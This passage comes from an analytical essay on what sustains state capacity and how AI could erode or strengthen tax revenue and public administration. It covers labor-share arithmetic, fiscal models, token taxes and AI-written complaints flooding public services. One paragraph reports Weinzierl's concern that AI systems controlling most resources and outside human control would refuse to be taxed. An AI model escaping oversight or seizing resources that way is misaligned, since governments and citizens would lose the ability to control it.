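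Goldstone's theory is also about governments falling, which is different from states losing capacity. Russia in the 1990s had severe fiscal distress and fierce conflict among elites but no mass uprising, and Yeltsin's government stayed in power even as it lost much of its ability to tax. The French monarchy fell in the 1790s, but the revolutionaries replaced its patchwork of provincial taxes with a national system that later governments kept.

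### What larger samples show

Studies of many countries avoid some of the problems of picking famous cases. Mark Dincecco's *Political Transformations and Public Finances* compares 11 European states between 1650 and 1913. It records when each government began to collect taxes under one national system and when a parliament gained regular control of the budget. States with both raised significantly more revenue than fragmented states under absolute monarchs.

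This supports the idea that elites pay more when they have a say in how the government spends. But the timing is hard to interpret, because wars and revolutions often changed a country's institutions and its need for revenue at the same time. Dincecco also measures how much a state raised over time, which is only indirect evidence of how it would cope with a sudden loss.

In *Laying the Foundations of the State*, Hanson (2019) used a version of the state capacity index he built with Rachel Sigman to study ten-year changes in about 140 countries since 1960. One unit on the index is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries differ, and the average country gained 0.16 units in ten years. The estimates below, except the one for land area, come from models that combine several explanations.

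| | Estimated effect on the change in capacity over ten years |
|---|---|
| Larger land area | none found |
| One more long-running rivalry with another state | +0.02 to +0.03 |
| Democracy score one unit higher | +0.12 to +0.15 |
| 50-point rise in the chance that two people belong to different ethnic groups | −0.06 to −0.11 |
| Former colony | −0.05 to −0.07 |

Size alone does not seem to matter, at least for states since 1960, which have had railways, radio and telephones. Rivalry has a small positive effect, but the index includes troop numbers and military spending, so a country with an enemy could score higher just by enlarging its army. Democracy has a larger effect, which is consistent across different measures of democracy. This fits the argument that people obey a government they regard as legitimate, though democracy could also help by letting voters punish incompetent officials.

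These models account for only about a fifth of the variation, and they mostly describe gradual growth, because large losses were rare. Of the countries with data for both 1975 and 2015, Libya lost the most (1.82 units), followed by Somalia, Iraq and Venezuela. The tenth-largest decline, in Nigeria, was only 0.30. Russia and the other Soviet successor states are missing from that list.

Several of the countries with the biggest losses depended on oil revenue. Hanson finds no effect of oil production on capacity once he controls for other factors, but an average effect can miss a rare but serious risk. A state may rely on oil revenue without harm for decades, then have nothing else to tax when a war or a fall in prices interrupts it.

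Strong states usually remain strong. Hanson and Sigman report that most countries with high state capacity scores in 1975 also had them in 2015. After they controlled for starting wealth and level of democracy, a country that scored one unit higher in 1960 had 59% more GDP per head in 2010. Part of the persistence is built into the index, though, because one of its 21 indicators is how long the country has had a state.

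A study of districts within a single empire comes closer to a fair test, since they all had the same government and fought the same wars. For *The Paradox of State Building*, Magiya (2021) collected local revenue figures for the Ottoman Empire from the 1860s to 1910. During wars, revenue rose more in districts where most people shared a religion and language, especially if officials shared them too. In mixed districts, the government spent more to collect each unit of revenue.

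Magiya argues that officials could not easily count or tax people whose language they did not speak. The Sunni Muslim Turks who dominated the government therefore paid more of the extra wartime taxes than the minorities did. Fear of revolt, or of the foreign powers that claimed to protect Christians, might also have made officials tax some districts less. Either way, an outside threat raised revenue mainly where the state could already reach people, which may help explain why war strengthened some states and broke others.

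### Ranking the features

| Rank | Feature | Best evidence for it | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tax base that can shift | Poland and Russia diverged after the same shock, and no case clearly contradicts it | Hard to recognize before the outcome is known |
| 2 | Elite stake in central revenue | Higher revenue in European states where parliaments controlled budgets | France in 1789 and the Ottoman recovery |
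| 3 | Separate legitimacy | Faster growth of capacity in democracies since 1960 | Russia under an elected president |
| 4 | Outside threat or anchor | Meiji Japan, and Ottoman revenue in wartime | Qing China, Charles I and Louis XVI |
| 5 | Manageable size | The contrast between Japan and China | The United States, the Ottoman recovery and the lack of any effect since 1960 |
| 6 | Merit officials | Little that concerns survival | Qing China, and Britain and the United States before their reforms |

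Only the top and bottom of this ranking are reasonably secure. Reclassifying two or three cases could change the order of the features in between, and some of them probably work only in combination. For instance, an outside threat helped most when a state could already tax its people.

The ranking is about whether a state keeps its capacity, not whether it governs well. Meiji Japan, one of the clearest successes in the table, executed the leaders of farmers' revolts. Hanson and Sigman deliberately left democracy out of their definition of state capacity, and Singapore, which has had one ruling party since independence, is among their 25 highest scorers. Merit recruitment ranks last, but it may matter a great deal to someone who needs an honest judge or a competent factory inspector.

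## Could AI erode governments' tax revenue?

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits, dividends and other income from capital. If AI moves income from workers to the people who own machines and software, revenue can fall relative to the economy even when everyone pays what they owe. Suppose a government taxes wages at 40% and capital income at 20%, and workers receive 60% of national income (the labor share). The government collects 24% of national income from workers and 8% from owners of capital, or 32% in total. If the labor share drops to 55%, it collects 22% and 9%, and the total falls to 31%.

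The average tax rate in the revenue identity has fallen, although no parliament voted to cut it. The government may still have more money to spend. If the original national income is 100 and AI also made the economy 10% larger, revenue would rise from 32 to 34.1. People who worry about the tax base usually compare revenue with the size of the economy, while those who dismiss the worry often compare it with last year's revenue.

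Taxes on labor provide about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to Wenger's (2026) RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* gives a figure of around 84%, but it counts all personal income tax, including what people pay on their investments. It gives a figure of 42% for Britain.

The loss also depends on which workers AI replaces. Wenger cites an estimate that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. These people pay higher rates of income tax than most workers, so each lost hour would cost the government more than average. If they find other jobs, the government can tax their new wages. The price of AI matters too, because competition between AI companies would pass much of the gain to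 customers, while a monopolist would keep it as profit.

### Is the labor share already falling?

In the United States, workers' share of the income that businesses produce fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, and records go back to 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). In *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, the news site Main Street Independent (2026) reports that, by a broader measure, pay and benefits are on track to make up less than half of US income in 2026, for the first time since 1929.

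AI cannot explain most of the fall in labor's share of US national income. In a speech described in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began falling in 2001. That was two decades before companies had AI that could write a report or a computer program. The latest fall was fast, at 0.9 percentage points in one quarter, but quarterly figures are volatile.

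Profits have risen as the labor share has fallen. Crosby reports that US corporate profits grew by 9%, or $400.9 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. This total covers all kinds of companies, so it is not evidence that AI firms are now earning what workers used to earn.

### How far would the labor share have to fall?

In May 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that the danger to the tax base was overstated. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* starts with annual tax revenue of $4.7 trillion and a labor share of 57%, using a different measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Normal economic growth would raise revenue to $4.9 trillion a year later. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion and stay there, the labor share would have to drop to about 52% in the first year, 47% in the second and 21% by the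 tenth. Over the previous 73 years it fell by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year.

The arithmetic is sound, but ITIF compares each year's revenue with the dollars collected in the first year, although prices, public-sector wages and pensions rise over ten years. The table shows what ITIF's thresholds imply for revenue as a share of GDP, assuming that revenue starts at 17% of GDP and GDP grows by 4.4% a year. These assumptions closely reproduce ITIF's figures.

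| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share at which revenue is still about $4.7 trillion | 57% | 52% | 47% | 21% |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 17% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 11.1% |

By the tenth year, the government would have lost more than a third of its revenue relative to GDP, but ITIF's test would only just have started to show a loss. The 4.4% annual growth also includes inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, $4.7 trillion would buy about 18% less after ten years.

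Another of ITIF's simplifications works against its own conclusion. ITIF subtracts the tax that workers no longer pay but doesn't add the tax that owners of capital would pay on the same income. By the tenth year, income equal to 36% of GDP would have moved from workers to owners. Taxing that income at even 10% would recover revenue equal to 3.6% of GDP.

ITIF's better argument is that displaced workers will find new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation, so the labor share will not fall far. This may be right, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labor share has fallen by about 0.4 points a year since 2000, four times the average that ITIF cites. At that pace, revenue would keep growing in dollars, as ITIF expects, but slowly shrink relative to the economy.

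### A model of European budgets

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, add government spending to the calculation. They ask what automation would do to a European government's deficit, before interest payments, if it left its tax rates alone:

**deficit = public services − labor tax rate × labor share − capital tax rate × (1 − labor share) − consumption tax rate × (1 − public services) − other taxes net of other spending**

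Each amount is a share of value added, the value of what the economy produces minus materials and other inputs. Public services are things like schooling and health care that governments pay for with taxes. The last term includes pensions and other cash benefits, and it stays constant as a share of value added in the main results.

The model divides the economy into a market sector and a public-service sector. Work in both consists of many small tasks. Machines and software can do some of them, and AI lets them do more. When a task can be automated, firms switch from labor to capital because capital is cheaper. Investors supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed world price, so output grows and wages rise, but income from capital rises much faster.

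A second problem is that higher wages raise costs more for public services than for market firms, because public services rely more on labor. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who argued in 1967 that services such as teaching would become steadily more expensive because they are hard to make more productive.

Bastani and colleagues fitted the model to 2023 data for the 27 countries of the European Union. Labor was taxed at 37.0% and capital at 19.6%, a gap of 17.4 points. Public services made up 18.3% of value added. In the benchmark scenario, AI takes over another 5% of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services. This reduces the labor share by about 4.5 points, and multiplying that by the 17.4-point gap gives a revenue loss of 0.79% of value added.

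The effect on the deficit then depends on whether the government expands public services as richer households want more health care and education, or keeps providing the same number of school places and hospital treatments.

| Change in the deficit, in percentage points of value added | Services grow with demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Income shifts to capital | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Public services change as a share of the economy | +0.09 | −2.45 |
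| Total (figures may not add up because of rounding) | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |

The Baumol effect is small. The main reason growth doesn't help the budget is that people want public services to grow along with everything else. If the government instead keeps services such as schools and hospitals at their current level, its budget improves, but only private consumption grows, by 17%. The government could expand services by 7.3% without a larger deficit, which is less than the 11.3% households would want.

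In the model's benchmark scenario, tax receipts grow by roughly 10% in real terms, because the economy grows faster than the average tax rate falls. The deficit also grows, by about two-thirds of the amount that the European Commission expects population ageing to add to public spending by 2070. Governments would have to fund that increase, but they would still be able to tax, so the situation would not resemble the collapse of Russian revenue in the 1990s.

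The deficit rises more in countries with a larger gap between tax rates on labor and capital. It rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap is about 7 points, and by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where the gap is 29. Automating public services faster does not help in most countries. It makes services cheaper, but it also turns more wages into lightly taxed capital income, while demand for services keeps rising with the economy. AI that makes teachers and doctors more productive without replacing them would reduce the deficit, because it lowers costs while preserving taxable wages.

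These are scenarios, not forecasts, and the size of the shocks is partly a guess. In the benchmark, the labor share falls about as much as it did in companies worldwide between 1975 and 2012. A shock twice as large would raise the deficit by 1.77 points. The model also assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that unemployment would reduce tax receipts and increase benefit payments, so the scenarios probably understate the pressure on budgets.

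The assumption of unlimited capital, by contrast, makes the projected deficit larger. If the stock of machines could not grow, displaced workers would compete for the remaining tasks and wages would fall by 9% to 10%. Lower wages would make public services cheaper to run, and the deficit would rise by only 0.47 points, although workers would be much worse off.

### Foreign owners, shifted profits and pensions

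The benchmark also assumes that Europeans own all the capital that AI adds, but much of it might belong to American or Chinese companies. Bastani and colleagues therefore consider a case in which foreign investors finance all of the new capital, so residents own only about 80% of all capital.

| Change in the deficit, in percentage points of value added | Services grow with demand | Services stay fixed |
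|---|---|---|
| Residents own all capital | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreigners own the new capital and pay tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own the new capital and pay tax where they use it | +0.8 | +0.2 |

When AI's owners pay tax only in their own country, the host government cannot tax their profits. It also collects no consumption tax from them, because they spend the money elsewhere. Its deficit would grow even if it froze public services. Who owns AI and which country has the right to tax it could therefore matter more to a European treasury than how many tasks AI performs.

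A government's legal right to tax profits raises little revenue if companies can move those profits elsewhere on paper. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to a related company in a low-tax country. In a hypothetical case, an AI company earns a profit of 60 in a country that taxes profits at 25%, so it owes 15. If it first transfers its model to a related company and pays that company 50 to use it, it declares a profit of 10 and owes 2.5. The related company pays 5% tax on the 50, so another 2.5 goes to a different government.

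AI models suit this method because they are valuable, easy to move and hard for a tax inspector to price. The research that Irwin and colleagues cite shows that the method exists, but it dates from 2009 to 2019 and concerns multinational and digital companies in general, so it doesn't show how much AI companies use the method now.

Governments could ease the pressure by letting pensions and other cash benefits grow more slowly than the economy. These benefits cost 17.6% of value added in the European Union, nearly as much as public services. The benchmark assumes that they grow as fast as the economy. Raising them only in line with wages would cut their cost by 1.5% of value added, and raising them only in line with prices would cut it by 2.0%. Either saving is larger than the 0.87-point increase in the deficit.

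Many governments could get this relief by keeping existing rules, but pensioners and people on benefits would fall behind everyone else. The calculation also assumes that the number of claimants stays the same, which is unlikely if AI displaces many workers. Voters who see the economy grow by 12% may also demand a share of the gains.

### When wages and consumption no longer provide enough revenue

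In Bastani and colleagues' analysis, workers still receive almost half of all income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider what happens if AI can do nearly all valuable work. They describe two stages. In the first, wages shrink to a small part of the economy, but people still consume most of what it produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes unrelated to human consumption.

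The first stage puts a ceiling on what any tax on wages can raise. A higher rate takes more from each worker but also discourages work, and the balance between these effects determines the maximum:

**maximum labor-tax revenue as a share of output = labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share)**

The term ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when tax takes more of their pay. The table uses a hypothetical value of 0.5.

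| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

If labor's share of income fell to 10%, even a 95% tax on labor income would raise less as a share of GDP than most rich countries collect today. The revenue could still grow in absolute terms if output grew enough, but it would be small relative to the economy.

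Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption instead. People eventually spend most of their income, whether it comes from wages or dividends, so a consumption tax reaches both. It is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on the wealth people already have. Unlike an annual tax on investment returns, a consumption tax with a constant rate does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a rate of about 37.5% could replace all US taxes.

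Such a rate would give people strong reasons to buy off the books or do more for themselves. The United States would also have to build much of the system. Brookings notes that consumption taxes play only a minor role in federal revenue, whereas many other rich countries have an extensive value-added tax.

A consumption tax fails in the second stage because AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. The government then has to tax capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, since cutting more today leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at about 4%.

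In one of their examples, capital starts at 1,000 and grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax raises 48 in the first year and lets capital grow by 15% a year. A 20% tax raises 240 in the first year but shrinks capital by 4% a year, so within a decade it brings in less per year than the 4% tax. The best rate in this example is 4%, but that depends heavily on people's preferences. If they care more about keeping consumption even over time, it rises to about 11%.

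In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), which comments on an earlier draft, the economist Matthew Weinzierl argues that the proposed taxes are less radical than they look. Most rich countries already have value-added taxes, and most governments tax dividends, capital gains and company profits. Economists advise against some of these taxes because they discourage investment, but Weinzierl thinks they also make people see the economic system as legitimate. Some lost investment would matter less in an economy that AI had made very rich. He worries more about the people who lose their careers, and would rather subsidize work than rely on a universal payment.

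Korinek and Lockwood accept part of this. In the final version of their paper, they write that current tax systems may be relatively well placed and that corporate income tax could become the basis for taxing AI. That tax would need rebuilding first, because deductions for equipment and interest now exempt much of the ordinary return on investment. When these deductions are generous, the effective tax rate on a debt-financed project can be negative.

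Weinzierl's doubt about the second stage is harder to answer. He asks why AI systems that control most resources, and that humans do not control, would allow anyone to tax them. The harvesting model can help a government choose a tax rate, but it assumes the government can collect the money. A government facing such AI systems would have lost its ability to enforce taxes, and a better tax code could not restore it.

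### Taxes on tokens, compute and robots

Legislators have begun to propose taxes aimed at AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from water fees for data centers to a tax on robotaxis, and argues that the AI boom benefits from favorable tax rules while contributing little public revenue. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). In September 2026, a US bill proposed taxing AI tokens to pay for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

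Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model processes, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge at the point of sale. With a 10% tax, a company that bills a customer $1 would pay the government 10 cents. Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would check the number of tokens. If that check failed, they would apply a rate based on average token use and, as a last resort, audit the model itself. They would then tell the government how much tax is due.

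The main attraction of a token tax is that the country where people use the AI would collect it, wherever the company declares its profits. This would protect revenue from profit shifting and help countries that have no large AI companies. The reason for counting tokens is less clear, since the same sentence produces different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. Taxing a percentage of the customer's bill would avoid much of that difficulty, but that is an ordinary sales tax on AI services, which a value-added tax can already provide. People who run a model on their own computers would have no bill to tax.

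Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt AI that businesses buy to produce other things. Taxing it would raise costs at every step of production and discourage firms from using a productive tool. But the exemption would cover a company that replaces its accountants with AI, so the tax would miss the purchases most likely to displace workers. A token tax with this exemption therefore cannot replace much of the lost revenue from wages. Taxing business purchases as well could raise more revenue but slow growth.

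Compute taxes fall on the hardware that runs AI, and robot taxes fall on machines. Both are taxes on investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save them for the second stage, when no other tax reaches AI's output. ITIF similarly objects to higher taxes on capital in general, which it fears would slow the adoption of AI and help China. Heavy taxes on data centers may also lead companies to build them in other countries. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued, however, that a robot tax could encourage inventors to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. They expect this to stop working once human labor has lost most of its value.

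Unusually high profits are a better target in principle. Economists call any return above what an investor needed to make the investment worthwhile "rent". Taxing rent does not discourage the investment, since the investor would have gone ahead for less. If a few AI companies gain lasting market power, their rents could be large, and Bastani and colleagues calculate that a higher profit share reduces the deficit when governments tax such profits more heavily than other capital income. But rent is hard to tell from luck. A company that earns an enormous profit may have taken a risk that ruined ten competitors, and a tax that ignores those failures would discourage future attempts.

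### A public stake in AI companies

A government could also hold shares in AI companies through a public wealth fund and use the dividends for public spending or payments to citizens. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as a form of insurance. The shares would become most valuable at about the time AI replaced most workers and revenue from wage taxes collapsed. If AI disappoints instead, the shares would earn little, but the government could still tax wages.

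At a return of 5% a year, the fund would need shares worth 20% of national income to replace lost revenue equal to 1% of national income. The government would have to buy those shares up front at market prices, which already include what investors expect AI to earn. It would come out ahead only if AI companies earned more than expected, which is the outcome it wants to insure against.

Taking shares in AI companies is cheaper for a government than buying them. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a national fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. In theory, taxing existing wealth does not harm the economy, because it can't discourage investments that were already made. But Korinek and Lockwood warn that such a tax can amount to expropriation, and that investors may not believe a government's promise to impose it only once.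 If investors expect a second tax, they will invest less or move their companies abroad.

Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology companies pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. OpenAI has itself called for AI taxes and a fund that pays returns directly to citizens, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*.

Any such fund would give the government a financial interest in the companies it is supposed to regulate. Russia's ministers in the mid-1990s could not risk ruining the 20 companies that supplied most of their revenue, and a government that depended on AI dividends might hesitate to shut down a dangerous but profitable model. It might also have less reason to answer to citizens whose taxes it no longer needed. A fund that bought shares across the whole economy would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would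 pay out less if AI companies took most of the gains.

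## Could AI weaken governments' administration and enforcement, or strengthen them?

Governments also have to answer letters, decide claims, inspect firms and punish people who break the law. AI could make each of these jobs easier or harder. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two dangers, both named after Leviathan, the giant that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes used as an image of the state. An "absent Leviathan" is a state too weak to keep order or provide basic services, because private actors with AI outmatch it. A "despotic Leviathan" is a state that uses AI to watch and control people so closely that they can no longer restrain it.

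The terms "absent Leviathan" and "despotic Leviathan" build on *The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that people are free only where state and society are both strong and roughly in balance. The corridor is narrow because each side keeps trying to gain power, and a new technology may help one more than the other. In Mann's terms, an absent Leviathan lacks infrastructural power, while a despotic one has plenty and faces few limits on using it.

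In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond expects AI to weaken democratic governments on balance, because private firms adopt it faster and constitutional rights that stop a government from gathering some kinds of evidence mostly do not bind companies. He contrasts Switzerland with Afghanistan, both mountainous countries with strong local loyalties. Swiss cantons govern themselves within a shared legal order, whereas Afghanistan's weak state left the Taliban an opening to supply order by force.

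The corridor theory is hard to test because nobody can measure the corridor's edges before a country crosses one. A country might also leave it on both sides at once if its government could read every citizen's messages but could not audit a large AI company. Evidence about particular tasks is therefore more useful than a single judgement about the whole state.

### Letters, claims and lawsuits that cost nothing to write

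Forms and legal language discourage people from making claims, and some governments keep them complicated for that reason. AI removes much of the effort. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use "flooding" for an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. (This Hammond is Lewis, not Samuel.) The two kinds of surge multiply:

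**workload = number of requests × time per request**

Suppose an office has 1,000 staff hours a month and receives 900 complaints that take an hour each. If AI raises the number of complaints by 30% and each takes 40% longer, the office needs 1,638 hours a month. After a year, its backlog would equal more than seven months of staff time.

Schmitz and his coauthors looked in 12 countries for public services flooded with AI-written submissions. From 2,288 candidate services, they kept 84 cases, in 11 countries, where demand had changed, AI could plausibly have caused the change, and an official or another reputable source blamed AI. In 58 of these cases, the source was an official. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims. But officials may blame AI for a surge caused by a policy change, and only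 some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In almost every case, people used a chatbot to write the text and submitted it themselves. The researchers did not yet see AI agents working through government websites on their own.

British public bodies report receiving more letters, and longer ones. According to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, local government lawyers say that most complaints are now up to ten times as long as before, and that the longest known one ran to about 200 pages. At least one body, Transport for London, has seen only a modest rise in numbers, with a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, 5% above its earlier peak.

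American federal courts have better data because they record whether each plaintiff has a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions.

| Average number of cases per quarter | Before ChatGPT's release | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 36,697 | 37,765 | +2.9% |
| Plaintiff has no lawyer | 4,152 | 6,423 | +54.7% |
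| Plaintiff has a lawyer | 31,654 | 30,637 | −3.2% |

A much larger share of the courts' cases came from people representing themselves, though the total number of cases did not grow much. That share was almost flat before ChatGPT and then rose by about three percentage points a year, which looks more like a technology spreading than a single rule change. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds only small increases where lawyers are cheap or the market supplies them, such as 0.5 percentage points in intellectual property cases. In Social Security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims, the share fell from 6.4% to 4.0%. This fits the idea that AI mostly helps people who could not get a lawyer.

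Cohen-Sasson could not observe who used AI, so he looked for its typical style in complaints about civil rights and certain other federal laws. After he adjusted for false positives, 13.9% of the freely written complaints showed that style. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and the flagged ones won no more often. The flagged share is smaller than the growth in such cases, so either many people used AI in ways he did not detect or something else also drove the increase.

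A government can quickly reduce demand by charging a fee, and Australia has considered bringing one back for freedom of information requests. People tend to file a claim when:

**chance of success × value of the claim > cost of preparing it + fee**

In the hypothetical example below, preparing a claim costs 150 without AI and 5 with it, and the fee is 60.

| Claim | Expected value | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a fee |
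|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of 1,000 | 50 | not filed | filed | not filed |
| 60% chance of 200 | 120 | not filed | filed | filed |
| 90% chance of 60 | 54 | not filed | filed | not filed |

The fee stops the weak claim in the top row, but it also stops the small, almost certainly valid one in the bottom row. Refunding the fee to people who win would solve this in the example, though a poor claimant would still have to find the money first. Hiring staff or using AI to sort the mail avoids the problem but takes longer. Schmitz and colleagues think governments can probably stop most floods, so access to services is more likely to suffer than the state's ability to function.

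AI-generated comments can also mislead officials about what the public wants. In June 2025 Southern California's air pollution agency considered rules to phase out gas appliances and received more than 20,000 comments against them. Government Technology, republishing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered lobbying platform, generated the comments. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* describes calls for an investigation into whether the opposition was largely fake. Two changed votes would have altered the result, but board members also had other reasons to vote no. And a mass email from real supporters is ordinary lobbying even if AI wrote it.

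### Companies that outmatch their regulators

Hammond's example of a regulator losing control predates the current AI boom. In about five years, taxis' share of New York's taxi and ride-hailing trips fell from roughly 90% to 10%, as companies such as Uber replaced a public commission's rules with their own ratings and prices. In the Foundation for American Innovation essays, he forecasts that the same will happen across the economy in the 2030s, with agencies able to enforce only a small fraction of their rules and AI accountants making tax returns too complicated to audit. This is a scenario, and the taxi case supports it less than it seems to, because New York later capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for drivers, which shows it had kept much of its power to regulate.

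Glaeser and Shleifer's model of subversion suggests that AI could affect enforcement by changing what it costs firms to fight a case. In the earlier example, the middle-sized firm obeyed the regulation because its $200,000 fine was less than the $300,000 cost of fighting. If AI lawyers cut that cost to $30,000, the firm would fight too, and only the small firm would still obey. AI could also help the regulator prepare cases that are harder to defeat, which would raise the cost again. The outcome depends on which side's costs fall faster, and public agencies usually buy new software more slowly than the firms they regulate.

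### Dependence on a few suppliers

Governments usually have to buy AI from private companies. In April 2026 the White House budget office published an inventory of 3,611 uses of AI at 56 federal agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 102 that run on Microsoft's Copilot, more than on any other product it mentions, and 25 that run on Anthropic's Claude. These are small shares of the total, but the counts do not measure how much work would stop if a supplier withdrew, and the inventory omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

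After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with the company and stop using its software. The order suggests that the government thought it could manage without this supplier, at least while competitors sold similar products. A government with only one capable supplier would have had to accept its terms or do without the technology, much as Louis XVI depended too heavily on his tax farmers to break with them. The refusal also shows that dependence on a supplier can restrain a despotic state, although a private company then decides the limits.

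### Officials who approve what they cannot check

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he could make every decision himself. No emperor could read all the reports from the provinces, so secretaries began to attach a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could approve a draft with a stroke of his red brush, but to reject it he had to work out a new answer. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI puts modern officials in the same position, because they keep the right to decide but the software that selects the documents and writes the draft largely determines the decision.

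Even diligent officials can end up approving AI-written decisions they haven't checked. Suppose a caseworker receives 60 of them in an eight-hour day and needs 30 minutes to check one properly. She can check 16 and must approve the other 44 unchecked. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, she signs about two bad decisions every day. Checking all 60 would take 30 hours and remove the reason for using AI.

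Niu expects such offices to absorb their mistakes quietly, so that fewer failures reach the public. Niu tested this with 80 observations from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. One measure was whether the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures, listed any incident in a country in a given year. The other was a United Nations index of how many public services a government provides online.

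| Outcome | Estimated effect of the online services index | Standard error | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident recorded | −1.004 | 0.498 | 10 |
| Any incident recorded, in a model that drops countries whose record never changed (log-odds) | −6.337 | 3.190 | 6 |
| Incidents relative to population | −0.018 | 0.124 | 10 |

The index runs from 0 to 1, so the top row means that a rise of 0.1 goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. The estimate is imprecise, and a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in 20. Niu accepts that one cannot tell from the data whether a government hides its failures or has fewer of them. The database also includes failures by private companies, such as self-driving car crashes, which better government websites seem unlikely to keep out of the news. The United Nations publishes the index only every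 second year, so the 80 observations contain less information than 80 independent ones would. The study therefore gives the theory little support, although the theory is plausible.

Two older scandals are more persuasive. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Caseworkers could in theory review each file, but flagged families had almost no way to clear their names. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove that the debts were wrong. In both cases, the government designed a process in which human judgement hardly mattered. Neither system needed generative AI, and neither case shows officials losing a skill they once had.

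Governments can also lose the ability to recognize AI's mistakes by dismissing the people who have it. Caputo points out that the United States is cutting its expert workforce while telling agencies to adopt AI faster. A February 2026 rule also made some career officials easier to fire. An agency that replaces its experts with AI before testing it may have nobody left who can recognize a wrong answer.

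### What 3,611 uses of AI have achieved

Federal agencies are using more AI, but the growth is hard to measure. Government Executive puts the 2024 total at 1,757 uses, which would mean a 105% rise over the next year. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 2,133 for 2024, which would make the rise 69%, and attributes some of it to wider reporting. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found a sharper increase in AI that writes text or produces images. Uses of this kind at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

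Many of the 3,611 uses are still plans. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where AI summarizes clinical records and answers calls. These totals don't measure whether veterans get faster or more accurate decisions, and they count a project that saves a clerk ten minutes a week the same as one that handles every call.

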